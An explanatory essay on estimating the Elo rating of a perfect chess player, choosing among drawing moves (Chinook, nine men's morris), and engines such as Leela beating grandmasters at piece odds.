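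Regan's 2025 notes contain more estimates that disagree. The scaled method gave 3193 for games from the second half of 2024. For January 2025, a straight line also came out too low, and only a curved fit reached about 3500. Fast online games gave more than 4600 on Chess.com's scale, though Regan thinks this may correspond to about 3800 after allowing for the faster play and Chess.com's higher ratings. He also counted how often players choose the engine's top move. Extrapolating that rate to 100% gives a rating above 5000. But at the search depths he uses, two leading engines pick the same best move in only about three positions out of four, so it makes little sense to treat 100% agreement as perfection.

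The engine that judges the moves is a large part of the problem. If a perfect player makes a winning sacrifice that the engine wrongly scores half a pawn below a quiet move, the analysis records an error of half a pawn. A player with zero recorded error always chooses a move that the engine scores highest, and so is probably about as strong as the engine. A reader of the 2016 article suggested that the rating at zero error was the engine's own. Regan agreed that the rating was for perfect play "as judged by the engine", and added that stronger engines and deeper searches had generally lowered it.

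The choice of engine used to judge the moves can affect the measured error, as the ten AlphaZero games available in 2017 show on a small scale. With Komodo as the judge, AlphaZero's average error was 0.019 pawns and Stockfish's was 0.027. With Stockfish 8 as the judge, the figures were 0.023 and 0.024, so most of AlphaZero's measured advantage disappeared. AlphaZero had won all ten games, but Regan thought the sample was too small to support any conclusion about ratings.

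Regan and Haworth wanted an engine far enough above the best humans to serve as a "relatively omniscient" guide. Such a guide is achievable for judging human play, but nobody has one for judging perfect play. Regan estimates that the engine in his 2025 analysis plays at about 3100–3200 under its time and depth limits. He trusts the method up to about 3100 and says any higher estimate from the same data needs other evidence. Even with that limit, the method can usually tell human play from computer play, which is what he needs to catch cheats.

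### Luck, draw rates and search depth

Other estimates do not need a judge. A very generous upper limit comes from imagining a player who chooses at random among all legal moves. Suppose there are 35 legal moves in each position, the player makes 40 moves in a game, and at least one move always keeps the draw. The chance of choosing a drawing move every time is at least (1/35)^40, and a draw is worth half a point, so

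p = 0.5 × (1/35)^40 ≈ 8.6 × 10^−63

Putting this into the formula for the largest lead gives about 24,825 points. A program that plays random moves earned a rating of 477 in an informal tournament of mostly eccentric chess programs, so the ceiling would be about 25,300.

We can lower the limit by imagining a player who avoids absurd moves and chooses at random among three sensible ones, at least one of which keeps the draw. Now p is 0.5 × (1/3)^40, or about 4.1 × 10^−20, and a perfect player could be rated at most 7,754 points above this player. Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating was 2882, is surely stronger than this player, so a perfect player's rating could be at most about 10,636.

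Both calculations assume that the game ends after 40 moves. Each extra move cuts the weaker player's chance to a third of what it was, which raises the limit by 191 points. Games between engines in the early 2000s averaged 64 moves, which would raise the limit of 7,754 to about 12,335, and a perfect player could try to prolong the game further. The limits are so high because the imaginary weaker player finds drawing moves only by luck, while a strong player usually has good reasons for choosing them.

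Draw rates can also be used to estimate a perfect player's rating. Rutman plotted the draw rates of humans and engines against their ratings and drew a straight line, which reaches 100% at a rating of 5237. He treats that as a rough lower limit for a perfect player, because players below it should still beat each other occasionally. He also expects the true curve to flatten as it approaches 100%, in which case a perfect player's rating could be much higher.

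Other extrapolations from draw rates give far lower numbers. A reader of Friedel's article calculated a ceiling of about 3800 around 2010 and now thinks 3700 may be closer. In the thread started by Chessqueen, Graham Laight wrote that he had always expected a maximum well over 4000, but that a new result, if confirmed, suggested about 3700. Engines rated well over a thousand points below 5237 already draw nearly every game from the normal starting position, so Rutman's straight line doesn't describe them. The lower estimates are open to Muller's objection to Karlsson, that a draw rate of 100% would show only that the remaining errors are too small to decide games between close rivals.

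The last method extrapolates from how much an engine gains by searching deeper. In 2013 Ferreira had the engine Houdini 1.5a play 24,000 games against itself at depths from 6 to 20 plies. He estimated its rating at depth 20 as 2894 and found a gain of 66.3 points per ply. If the gain stayed the same and 80 plies were enough to see to the end of the game, perfect play would have a rating of

2894 + 60 × 66.3 = 6,872

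If a game takes 128 plies, the same calculation gives more than 10,000.

The gain from each extra ply probably shrinks as depth increases. In *Elo Increase per Doubling*, Hair fitted a curve to results for Houdini that puts this gain at 681 × depth^−0.903, or about 85 points at depth 10, 45 at depth 20 and 13 at depth 80. Adding up the gains from depth 21 to depth 80 gives only about 1,335 points, for a rating of about 4,200. Going on to 128 plies gives about 4,700. *The New Chess World Champion* also reports that estimates of the benefit from doubling an engine's speed fell from 50 points to about 30 in ten years.

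### Why the answers are thousands of points apart

The disagreement is easier to judge if we convert each ceiling back into results. If an engine rated 3700, a round number, never beats a perfect player, we can use the Elo formula to calculate how often it would have to draw for each ceiling to be right.

| Rating of the perfect player | Where the number comes from | How often the 3700 engine would draw |
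|---|---|---|
| 3891 | assumed minimum score of 25% | one game in 2 |
| 4000 | Friedel's estimate | three games in 10 |
| 4,200 | search depth, with shrinking gains | one game in 9 |
| 5,237 | straight line through draw rates | one game in 3,500 |
| 6,872 | search depth, with constant gains | one game in 43 million |
| 10,636 | luck among three sensible moves | one game in 10^17 |

The table omits the zero-error estimates of 3200 to 3571 because they are below the engine's rating. They mostly reflect the strength of the engine that judged the moves. The number in the last row is only an upper limit, so it doesn't conflict with the others.

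The ratings of 5,237 and 6,872 in the table are much higher than their straight lines can support. To earn them, a perfect player would have to beat a top engine almost every time from a position that is probably a draw. In nearly every game, the engine would need to have a weakness that a perfect player could exploit to win, even though other engines hardly ever find one. Nobody has ruled this out. But a steady rise in rating per ply, measured between versions of one engine that often beat each other, is poor evidence for it, because the rise has less room to continue as draws become more common.

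The minimum-score bound has the clearest reasoning, and people can try to refute its premise by building an opponent that scores more than 75% against Stockfish. If they keep failing, a ceiling within about 200 points of the best engine becomes more believable. The perfect player's rating would also depend on how it chooses among moves that keep the draw, since some are much harder for an opponent to answer than others.

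### A small gap in rating can hide a large gap in accuracy

Even if someone established that a perfect player would be rated only 20 points above the best engine, that wouldn't be enough to show that the engine was almost perfect. We would also need to know how rating points relate to mistakes.

Suppose an engine makes 60 moves a game and has a fixed chance q of making a losing mistake on each move. Against a perfect opponent, it loses if it makes any such mistake and draws otherwise, so its expected score is (1 − q)^60/2.

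| Losing mistakes | Engine's expected score | Perfect player's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move in 100 | 27.4% | 170 Elo |
| 1 move in 1,000 | 47.1% | 20 Elo |
| 1 move in 10,000 | 49.7% | 2 Elo |

An engine that made a losing mistake on one move in 100 would lose 45% of its games to the perfect player, but it would still score high enough to meet Regan's definition of top-class if it did no worse against anyone else. Reducing the mistakes from one move in 1,000 to one in 10,000 would add only 18 rating points, and another tenfold reduction could add at most two more.

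None of this counts the mistakes an engine would make in positions that its games never reach.

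## Can one perfect player be better than another?

If a game is a draw with perfect play, there can be many different perfect players, because several moves often keep the draw. These players can win at very different rates against imperfect opponents, depending on which of those moves they choose. Estimates of a perfect player's rating usually assume there is only one such player.

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show this exactly. Every opening move keeps the draw. If X opens in a corner, O has to take the centre, because the other seven replies lose. If X opens in the centre, O has to take a corner. If X opens on an edge, O can take the centre, either corner next to X, or the opposite edge. Suppose O can go wrong only on this first reply.

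| X opens in | Replies that keep the draw | How often O loses if O replies at random | How often O loses if O takes the centre when it is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| a corner | 1 of 8 | 88% | never |
| an edge | 4 of 8 | 50% | never |
| the centre | 4 of 8 | 50% | 50% |

The corner is the best opening against an O who replies at random. If O has learned only to take the centre, and replies at random when it is taken (last column), the corner wins nothing and X should take the centre first. All of these openings are perfect play, so the rules alone don't make one better than another.

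### Three ways to choose a move in a drawn position

Suppose chess is a draw and someone has a tablebase covering all 32 pieces. The simplest perfect player would look up every legal move and choose at random among those that keep the draw. It would be as likely to open with a rook's pawn as with a centre pawn, and it would often give away small advantages. As its position got worse, fewer moves would keep the draw, but there would always be at least one. It would never lose, but its opponents would spend much of the game in comfortable positions where they were unlikely to make a losing mistake.

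In *Is chess fundamentally harder to "effectively" solve than Go?*, PAllen compares this player to an exaggerated version of Peter Leko, a grandmaster who was known for drawing. PAllen expects the player to draw with today's top engines even more often than they draw with each other.

A second perfect player could use Stockfish to choose among the moves that preserve the tablebase result. It would put as much pressure on opponents as Stockfish normally does, without Stockfish's occasional losing mistakes. It would probably win more games than the random chooser against almost anyone, though both would be equally accurate.

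A third player could aim directly at the highest expected score against a particular opponent, choosing the move with the largest value of

P(win) + ½ P(draw)

This player doesn't have to keep the draw, so it may not be perfect. We can work out when a losing move would be worth the risk. Say that after a safe move the opponent makes a losing mistake with probability a, and the game is otherwise drawn. The safe move then scores ½ + a/2. Now say that after a losing move the opponent fails to find the win with probability b. The best that can happen after such a failure is a win for the player who took the risk, so the losing move scores at most b. It can pay only if

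b > ½ + a/2

If a is 10%, the opponent must miss the win more than 55% of the time. Against an opponent who finds the win at least half the time, the risk is never worth taking. But if an engine consistently misevaluates a certain sacrifice, b could be close to 1, and a player who knew this could play the sacrifice repeatedly.

PAllen thinks that a player with a full tablebase and a list of all the positions an engine misjudges could beat that engine in nearly every game. Regan finds a minimum score of 25% for Stockfish plausible, but if PAllen is right, that figure is far too high, unless slightly randomising Stockfish's moves would protect it enough. Nobody has such a list, so PAllen's claim remains a guess.

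PAllen also describes an opponent whom nobody could exploit in this way. It uses a tablebase, but in drawn positions it plays a losing move with probability 1/k, decided by a random process such as radioactive decay. A perfect player can still win more often against it by avoiding early draws and prolonging the game, so PAllen isn't quite right to conclude that a perfect player could not improve on simply using the tablebase. With k = 100, the opponent has about a 33% chance of playing a losing move over 40 moves in drawn positions, and about a 63% chance over 100.

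### Results that one rating cannot represent

PAllen predicts that the random perfect player would never lose a match but would finish behind a top engine in a tournament. Suppose that, against a group of slightly weaker engines, the top engine scores 60% and the perfect player scores 52%. By the Elo formula, the engine is rated 70 points above the group and the perfect player 14 points above it. This 56-point gap gives the engine an expected score of 58% against the perfect player, but the engine can't score more than 50% because the perfect player never loses.

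TeethWhitener, another contributor to the thread, doubted this would happen. The engine would have to beat opponents who drew with the perfect player, but the perfect player always wins after an opponent makes a losing mistake, and an engine might not. PAllen replied that engines head for positions in which similar engines tend to make mistakes, so their opponents make more of them. Both effects are real, and we can't tell from the argument alone which is larger.

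The conflict gets worse when one player specialises. Suppose the players are the random perfect player, a strong engine, and a specialist who has studied that engine and plays losing moves the engine fails to punish. The scores below are invented.

| Player | Against the engine | Against the specialist | Against the perfect player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 90% | – | 40% | 1.30 |
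| Perfect player | 52% | 60% | – | 1.12 |
| Engine | – | 10% | 48% | 0.58 |

When everyone plays the same number of games against everyone else, the best-fitting Elo ratings rank players by total score. The specialist therefore gets the highest rating, and the formula predicts that it will beat the perfect player, even though it loses to that player. A similar reversal occurs among real players. Stockfish is stronger than Leela in normal games, but a version of Leela trained to start without its queen does better than Stockfish against humans at that handicap.

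The results can also form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In a game that is a draw under perfect play, all three players must be imperfect, since nobody can average more than half a point against a perfect player. Such a circle might arise if each player had studied the next one's weaknesses. No set of three ratings can predict it, because A's rating would have to be above B's, B's above C's, and C's above A's.

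### Early attempts in checkers and chess endgames

The checkers program Chinook had this problem in tournaments around 1990. Marion Tinsley, the world champion, remarked that to Chinook one draw was as good as another. Schaeffer writes in *Checkers* that in eight of its 32 games at the US National Open, the program evaluated the position as a draw by move 10. It won two of those games because its opponents couldn't see as far ahead and made mistakes. The other six ended in quick draws that Chinook had done nothing to make difficult for its opponents. At another event, it had a large advantage that was not quite enough to win, but it chose so poorly among the drawing moves that its opponent soon refused a draw and played on for another 90 minutes.

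Schaeffer's first remedy was to add a small fraction to the score of each drawn position, based on Chinook's ordinary evaluation of the position. Chinook would still choose any advantage over a draw, but among draws it would choose the one with the highest evaluation. Schaeffer knew that this left out much of what makes a draw difficult. An opponent may easily neutralise a lasting advantage, but fall into a trap in a completely level position by playing the natural move.

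Schaeffer and Lake report that by 1996 Chinook was scoring drawn positions over a wider range, from +1/3 of a checker for the most promising to −1/12 for the least. The upper limit was high enough that Chinook sometimes chose a difficult draw over a small advantage elsewhere. They credited the scheme with turning several drawn tournament games into wins. In a 1994 test match against Derek Oldbury, the official human champion, Chinook won three games and drew nine, and it had announced a draw in all three games it won.

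Schaeffer and Lake proposed the term "ultra-strongly solved" for a game that has both a strong solution and a strategy for exploiting fallible opponents. They warned that the most difficult move for an opponent is hard to find because difficulty usually depends on that opponent's strengths and weaknesses.

Haworth, in *Reference Fallible Endgame Play*, turns this dependence into a calculation for chess endings. The model describes a player by a single number c, which stands for competence. When this player is winning, each available position that is a moves from converting the win has a probability proportional to

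a^(−c)

When c = 0 the player chooses at random, and when c is large the player almost always chooses the fastest win. The best defence can therefore change with c. Suppose, as an invented example, that a defender has two moves, both of which lose in 10 more moves against the best reply. After move A, the attacker's three possible replies leave 10, 11 and 11 moves to go. After move B, they leave 10, 10 and 30.

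| Attacker's competence | Average distance after A | Average distance after B |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 10.7 | 16.7 |
| c = 10 | 10.4 | 10.0 |

Move B is better against an attacker who might make an enormous mistake. A competent attacker avoids those but may not notice a difference of one move, so move A is better against them.

Haworth found the same kind of crossover in two games between the grandmaster Walter Browne and Belle, Ken Thompson's chess program. Browne had a winning ending, queen against rook, but had to make progress within 50 moves or allow a draw. Belle defended from a table of best moves and apparently chose at random when the table rated several equal. Browne drew the first game and won the second on the fiftieth move. At one point Belle had four rook moves that the table rated equal. In Haworth's model, one is best against players with c below 19.7, another from 19.7 to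 36, a third above 36, and the fourth is never best.

Haworth estimated Browne's competence, c, by starting with several possible values and increasing the probability of those that best predicted each move Browne played. This gave roughly c = 20. Against such a player, the best choices would have gained Belle about 0.3 of a move, which Haworth thinks might have been enough for a second draw. Belle would probably never have benefited from choosing a move that loses faster against the best reply in the hope of confusing Browne. In another position from this ending, a king move that shortens the defence by one move is better only against players with c below 2.5, who play almost at random.

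People do play worse when a program chooses its moves this way. In *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, Jansen (1992) calls this speculative play and tests it in the same ending. Jansen studied the rules of thumb that people use there and built a program that took them into account when choosing a defence. People made larger errors on average against this program than against a standard one that followed the endgame table.

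In *Agent Plasticity* (2026), language models modify a game engine between test games. One of them, Claude Fable 5, changed how its chess engine valued draws near the move limit. In a later game against a weakened Stockfish, the engine kept the game going until Stockfish made a mistake on move 124, and checkmated it on move 136. This is a single game, but it shows how a rule for valuing draws can produce a win without improving the engine's judgement of anything else.

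### Sorting the draws in nine men's morris

Chess endings have few pieces, and Chinook was not a perfect player. Nine men's morris allows a better test because computers can store the value of every position in the game. Gasser (1993) announced in *Nine Men's Morris is a DRAW* that the starting position is a draw.

The Chessprogramming wiki's *Nine Men's Morris* gives the rules. The board has 24 points, and each player has nine stones. Players take turns placing their stones, then slide them to neighbouring points. A player who gets three in a row, called a mill, removes one of the opponent's stones. A player with fewer than three stones, or with no legal move, loses. In the version Gasser solved, a player with exactly three stones can jump to any free point, which is why three stones can often hold out against six.

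An ordinary perfect player often only draws this game, even against novices. Gévay and Danner wanted one that would aim for draws in which the opponent was in trouble. Their method sorts the draws in four steps.

The program first groups positions by how many stones each player has on the board and how many each still has to place. One group contains all positions with six stones against three and none left to place. Play can stay in this group for a long time, until a player makes a mill and removes a stone.

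It then gives every group a score. For groups in which play can go back and forth, it takes one side's point of view and counts all the positions, whichever side is to move:

score = (wins + ½ × draws) / number of positions

A side's score in a group of positions is the average number of points it would get if both players played perfectly from every position in the group, with a draw counting as half a point. With six stones against three, the player with six wins 40% of the positions where it is their turn and draws the rest. Where it is the opponent's turn, the player with six wins 3% and draws 97%. The two sets are the same size, so the score is (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.03 + 0.485)/2, or about 0.61. When both sides have the same number of stones, the score is always one half.

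Next, the program orders the groups and replaces their scores with ranks. Equal groups have rank 0, good groups have positive ranks and bad groups have the matching negative ranks. Wins rank above all the groups and losses rank below them. Gévay and Danner also tried a simpler ranking based only on the difference in the number of stones.

Finally, the program carries the ranks backwards through the game, much as ordinary retrograde analysis carries back wins and losses. It starts with the most extreme results and works towards the middle. If a player's best move leads to a position worth −112 to the opponent, the player's position is worth +112. Each drawn position ends up with the rank of the group in which the game will settle if both sides choose the best-ranked moves.

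The program can't determine in advance which games will settle in a group, because one player may be able to leave for a better group. Gévay and Danner solved this by storing each rank relative to the current group. A position that the procedure never marks keeps a relative rank of 0, which means the best-ranked play stays in that group. When several moves lead to the same final group, the program chooses the one that keeps play in better groups for as long as possible on the way and in worse groups as briefly as possible.

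The resulting player still never turns a draw into a loss. It ranks all draws between wins and losses, so it differs from an ordinary perfect player only in how it chooses between moves that lead to the same result.

One of the program's wins against a strong human shows how the method works. The human first made a placement that lowered the rank of the position, when only one other move would have kept it at 0. A second weak move let the program head for an ending with six stones against three, and again only one move would have avoided this. Neither move was a mistake by ordinary standards, because the position was still a draw. The human's third weak move lost the game. Gévay and Danner report that opponents heading for the six-against-three ending almost always make a mistake before reaching it.

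### How many more games the sorted draws won

Gévay and Danner tested three perfect players against an imperfect search program. One used the ordinary strong solution, and the other two used the ultra-strong solution with different rankings. Each match had at least 200 games, and the players switched sides after every game. The table shows the share of games that each perfect player won.

| Positions the opponent searched per move | Ordinary perfect play | Ranking by results in each group | Ranking by stone difference |
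|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2 million | 17% | 57% | 52% |
| 0.2–0.4 million | 21% | 42% | 51% |
| 0.4–0.8 million | 17% | 28% | 36% |
| 0.8–1.6 million | 12% | 25% | 32% |

Perfect players can't lose from a drawn starting position, so all the other games were draws. Even the smallest improvement over ordinary play, from 17% to 28%, is larger than chance would usually produce in matches of this length.

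In the first row, ordinary perfect play scored 58.5% against the search program, which puts it about 60 Elo points higher. The version that ranked groups by their results scored 78.5%, which puts it about 225 points higher. The two perfect players would draw every game against each other, but their scores against the search program put them 165 points apart.

Their advantage shrank as the opponent searched more, falling from 35 percentage points to 20 for the stone-difference ranking. It must eventually disappear, since nobody can beat a perfect opponent. But the longest of these searches took less than a second per move, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain against a much stronger program. Top chess engines rarely lose from the normal starting position, so a better choice of draws might gain less against them.

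The ultra-strong player also did better against people. On a games website, the ordinary perfect player won 11 of 47 games (23%) against players with the master title, while the ultra-strong player won 18 of 36 (50%). The ultra-strong player also won 6 of 19 games against the strongest player on the site. These samples are small, and the two programs may not have met equally good masters, so the results are useful mainly because they agree with the matches against the search program.

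Related games suggest when the method helps most. In Lasker Morris, where each player has ten stones and can slide a stone before placing them all, the starting position is also a draw, but it has a high rank for the first player. On the website, the ultra-strong program won all 16 of its games as first player and drew two of 17 as second player, though it faced few strong opponents. In Morabaraba, only 4.6% of positions are draws, and the second player starts from a lost position. The ultra-strong program gained nothing as second player, because it differs from ordinary perfect play only in drawn positions.

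### Skill at the game or skill at beating people?

One objection is that the ultra-strong player has become better at beating people without getting better at nine men's morris. This is correct if "better" means more accurate, because neither kind of perfect player makes errors. The program that Danner and Gévay offer for download in *Malom* can switch between the two kinds while using the same database.

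Gévay and Danner calculated the ranking from counts of stones or from the numbers of won, drawn and lost positions, without studying anybody's games. It still worked against both humans and a search program, which make mistakes for different reasons. So some draws must be difficult for many kinds of opponent, and it is possible to find some of them from the rules of the game.

This counts against PAllen's view that a player can't prefer one drawing move to another without a model of the opponent's errors. PAllen could answer that the ranking is itself a crude model, because it assumes that opponents are more likely to lose from groups that contain more lost positions. That is a fair description, but this model is general, unlike a list of one engine's blind spots. A player who learns it learns something about the game that also applies to new opponents.

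The ranking is also far from the best possible. When Gévay and Danner ranked groups by their results, 64% of the drawn positions in the standard game had rank 0, including the starting position. The program could not use rank to choose among these positions, so many games still ended in draws. They also thought that the program chose a group with eight stones against nine too often, and it won more games after they lowered that group's rank by hand. Ranking by stone difference left only 3% of the drawn positions at 0 and did better at three of the four search settings, although they had expected it to do worse.

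They also tried choosing among the best-ranked moves by looking only one step ahead, for example by picking the move that leaves the opponent the fewest good replies. This had no significant effect. Counting safe replies works for the first move of tic-tac-toe against an opponent who replies at random, but an opponent who searches ahead can quite easily find the only safe reply if the alternatives lose at once.

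Gévay and Danner also suggest improving their method by treating the two players differently. The method gives a group a rank near 0 when almost every position in it is a draw, because neither side has an advantage. But such a group is bad for a perfect player hoping for a mistake, because the opponent can make many weak moves and still draw. A ranking that recorded which player was fallible could help the perfect player avoid these groups, but it would require storing twice as many positions.

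## How large a handicap can the best engines give and still win?

Gévay and Danner's program started from a drawn position, from which it could not lose. A harder test of skill against fallible opponents is to start from a lost position. In an odds game, the stronger side starts with a handicap, such as a missing piece or less time. The handicap at which both sides score equally measures the gap in skill between them.

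*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, puts AlphaZero's strength at about 3500 Elo and, citing the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, the value of a pawn at about 200 Elo. It predicts that AlphaZero would play at about 1500 without its queen, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably crush it. The post concludes that even superhuman intelligence can't overcome a disadvantage as large as a missing queen.

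A lead of 1,000 rating points corresponds to an expected score of 99.7%, so the engine should get about one point in every 300 games, which is easy to check.

Games without a handicap are a poor way to measure an engine's further progress against people, because the engine already wins nearly all of them. If an engine is 1,000 rating points stronger than its opponent, another 100 points raise its expected score only from 99.7% to 99.8%. The same 100 points raise it from 50% to 64% if a handicap has made the match even.

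### How Leela plays from a lost position

An ordinary engine looks for the move that does best against the strongest replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses against those replies, so its evaluations hardly distinguish a move that makes the game harder for the opponent from one that trades pieces and makes the opponent's win easier. Joshi (2025) writes in *Search-contempt* that before 2023 even the top engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 when giving odds.

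Leela's neural network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in a position, and suggests which moves the search should examine first. The developers' first remedy, contempt, adjusts the estimates to allow for a weaker opponent. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) suggests a setting for knight odds that treats the opponent as 250 points weaker. A complicated position can then get a higher value than a simple one, even if both are equally lost against good play.

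Contempt doesn't change which moves the network suggests, so the search must examine at least 10,000 positions before the setting has its full effect. Contempt also works poorly with larger handicaps. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the engine was especially bad at playing without a bishop, because it ignored the pawn weaknesses caused by the missing bishop.

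The developers then trained networks for particular handicaps. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training on knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitates strong human play. Kolby Mcgowan, who generated some of the later training games, explains in Kaufman's thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the two sides never swap colours. The network therefore learns to give odds with one colour and to predict human moves from the other. Kaufman says the developers used 100,000 to 500,000 games for each network, and would have needed millions if they hadn't started from an existing strong network.

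Joshi's contribution, search-contempt, changes the search itself. Normally, as Leela examines a position more deeply, it concentrates on the opponent's best replies. If it finds a refutation of a trap, it stops considering the trap worthwhile. Search-contempt lets the search judge the opponent's replies normally for a small number of visits, L, and then freezes the proportions. If n(a) of those first L visits went to reply a, then on every later visit

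probability of examining reply a = n(a)/L

The search still treats its own moves normally, so it can look deeply for ways to exploit an opponent who doesn't look as deeply.

A small invented example shows the effect. Count a certain win for the engine as +1 and a certain loss as −1. The engine can play a quiet move worth −0.6, or set a trap. If the opponent makes the natural reply to the trap, the position is worth +0.5 to the engine, and if the opponent finds the refutation, it is worth −0.9. Suppose L is 10 and the natural reply got eight of the first ten visits. The trap is then worth

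0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.9) = 0.22

and the engine plays it. An ordinary search would give more and more visits to the refutation, the value of the trap would fall towards −0.9, and the engine would choose the quiet move.

Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions examined per move | Games won with ordinary search | Games won with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
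| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, examining 20,000 positions a move gave worse results than examining 800. Deeper search normally makes an engine more accurate, but here it made the engine stop setting traps that this opponent would have fallen for. Joshi doesn't say how many games these results are based on, but the developers had already noticed the problem and limited the search to about 800 positions a move at queen odds. Search-contempt added around 150 Elo to the odds bots' results against people online.

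The problem is not completely solved. Mcgowan says the newer versions spend part of their search on ordinary analysis to avoid blunders, and that with enough time the search still finds the refutations of its own tricks and rules them out.

### Results against grandmasters and masters

The bots play on the website Lichess and run mostly on Kaufman's home computers. By December 2025 they had played over a million games, nearly 700,000 of them at queen odds. The table lists some of the results against strong players whose identities are known, with Leela's score first.

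| Handicap | Time per player | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| knight | blitz | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | 14–2 |
| rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | 9.5–4.5 |
| rook | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| queen for a knight | mostly 3 minutes + 1 second | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | 14–20 |
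| queen | 3 minutes | Jaan Ehlvest, 2025 | 3–1 |
| queen | 1 minute | Nikita Petrov, 2025 | 12 wins, 12 draws, 9 losses |

Nakamura is one of the best blitz players in the world. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman (2025) writes that Nakamura was surprised to lose the rook-odds match because he had thought an extra rook would help him much more than an extra knight. He also had the first move in eight of the 14 games. Kaufman had upgraded the computer between the two matches but thought this helped only modestly. Nakamura also drew a match at queen odds in bullet chess, where each player has about a minute for the whole game.

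In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could win a 30-game blitz match against Leela, with Leela giving up its queen in return for one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, played at three minutes or an equivalent speed. Kaufman then allowed an extra second a move. Several grandmasters still failed, and Xiong won the prize only after losing on his first day. International master Felix Xie had the next best result at the slower speed, losing 32–25.

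Kaufman then began a challenge in which Leela played without its two knights and each side had three minutes on the clock. He expected that only a player of about Xiong's strength could win it, though the international master Kacper Drozdowski had just beaten the bot convincingly in test games with an extra second per move.

All of these games were fast except Lenderman's, and even his were much shorter than ordinary tournament games. The best evidence from slow games comes from an event at the Jerusalem Club on 29 November 2025, which Uri Blass organised and partly funded. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives the details. Nineteen players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. They worked out their moves on real boards and entered them online. Prize money for wins and draws gave them a reason to play seriously, and Kaufman says the set-up ruled out cheating.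 Leela played at blitz speed, with up to 12 games running at once on a single graphics card.

In 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five. Its human opponents had an average rating of 2166 from FIDE, the international chess federation. Leela's 71% score corresponds to a rating 155 points above theirs, or a performance rating of 2321. If the games were independent, allowing for chance alone gives a range of roughly 2220 to 2460 for that rating. Many of the players were young and improving, so their ratings may have been too low, which would make Leela's performance rating too low as well.

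Leela's performance rating was higher against stronger opponents, at 2417 against the nine titled players. Kaufman explains that the program evaluates its position as if the opponent were strong enough to score 50% at those odds, so it often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening has gone badly. Weaker players accept these draws, while stronger players play on and sometimes lose.

Kaufman used the event to estimate the FIDE rating at which a person would break even in slow games.

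| Handicap | Break-even rating in slow games |
|---|---|
| knight | about 2600, a strong grandmaster |
| rook | about 2400, an international master |
| two knights | about 2000 for established adult players |

The two-knight figure is the least reliable because Leela played only five such games in Jerusalem, with a performance rating of 1743. Kaufman preferred a higher number because three of the games were against juniors aged 12 or 13 whom he considered underrated. For games with 45 minutes instead of 90, he would add about 100 points to the break-even ratings for knight and rook odds.

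### Was the queen-odds prediction right?

The prediction was wrong in blitz. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Restrepo, 2025) quotes Kaufman's account of the four games between Leela and Ehlvest, a former world number five who was 63 and rated 2532. Leela won three, none of them on time, although Ehlvest thought he had lost the match mainly by moving too quickly. Four games is a very small sample, but a player with an expected score of 99.7% would almost never lose three out of four.

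Petrov's games against Leela support the same conclusion. Leela played without its queen and moved second, and Petrov scored 45% over 33 one-minute games (Kaufman, 2025, in the same thread).

Kaufman writes in his account of the Jerusalem event that a person needs to be close to international master strength to break even at queen odds in blitz. If that means a rating of about 2400, a grandmaster rated 2500 should score about 64% against the engine. Playing without a queen would then lower the engine's effective rating by about 1,100 points from the assumed 3500, instead of 2,000.

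For slow games, the prediction is probably right, although none of these results comes from a slow game at queen odds. Kaufman puts the break-even rating for two-knight odds at about 2000, and a queen is a bigger handicap. A grandmaster rated 2500 would therefore be at least 500 points above the break-even rating for queen odds and should score 95% or more. Kaufman's figures for single pieces point the same way. He values a missing knight at 3 pawns, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8. Going from knight odds to rook odds adds one pawn to the handicap and lowers the break-even rating by 200 points. At the same rate, the four additional pawns for queen odds would lower it by another 800 points to 1600, close to the post's 1500. This extrapolation from two rough estimates is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to expect a grandmaster to struggle.

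Kaufman's own results fit this pattern. At 78, he usually loses to the queen-odds bot in blitz but usually beats it in rapid games, which give each player more time.

The post's arithmetic fails in blitz because a piece doesn't have a fixed value in rating points. Beginners often lose their queens by accident, so an extra queen helps them much less than it helps a master. A perfect opponent with an extra queen would win every game, however strong the engine was. The handicap is therefore worth more rating points to a more accurate player, and people play more accurately when they have more time. The Leela team's guide to its piece-odds bot, which plays mainly fast games, puts a point of material at only about 70 Elo, compared with the post's 200.

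The prediction was about AlphaZero, which had neither contempt nor training in odds games. Given Joshi's description of engines before 2023, AlphaZero might well have lost to a grandmaster when playing without its queen, even in blitz. But the post used this example to argue for a limit on any superintelligence. Part of that limit came from how engines chose their moves, and developers removed much of it in about two years.

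### Winning only after a mistake

Starting a rook down with nothing in return almost certainly loses against perfect play, so every game that Leela wins or draws at these odds contains at least one human mistake. Graham Laight makes this point in a thread about the 2026 challenge, adding that the odds bots are designed to induce such mistakes. A perfect opponent would beat Leela every time at these odds, but would also beat a perfect player. The results therefore show how much an engine can exploit human mistakes, not how close it is to perfect play.

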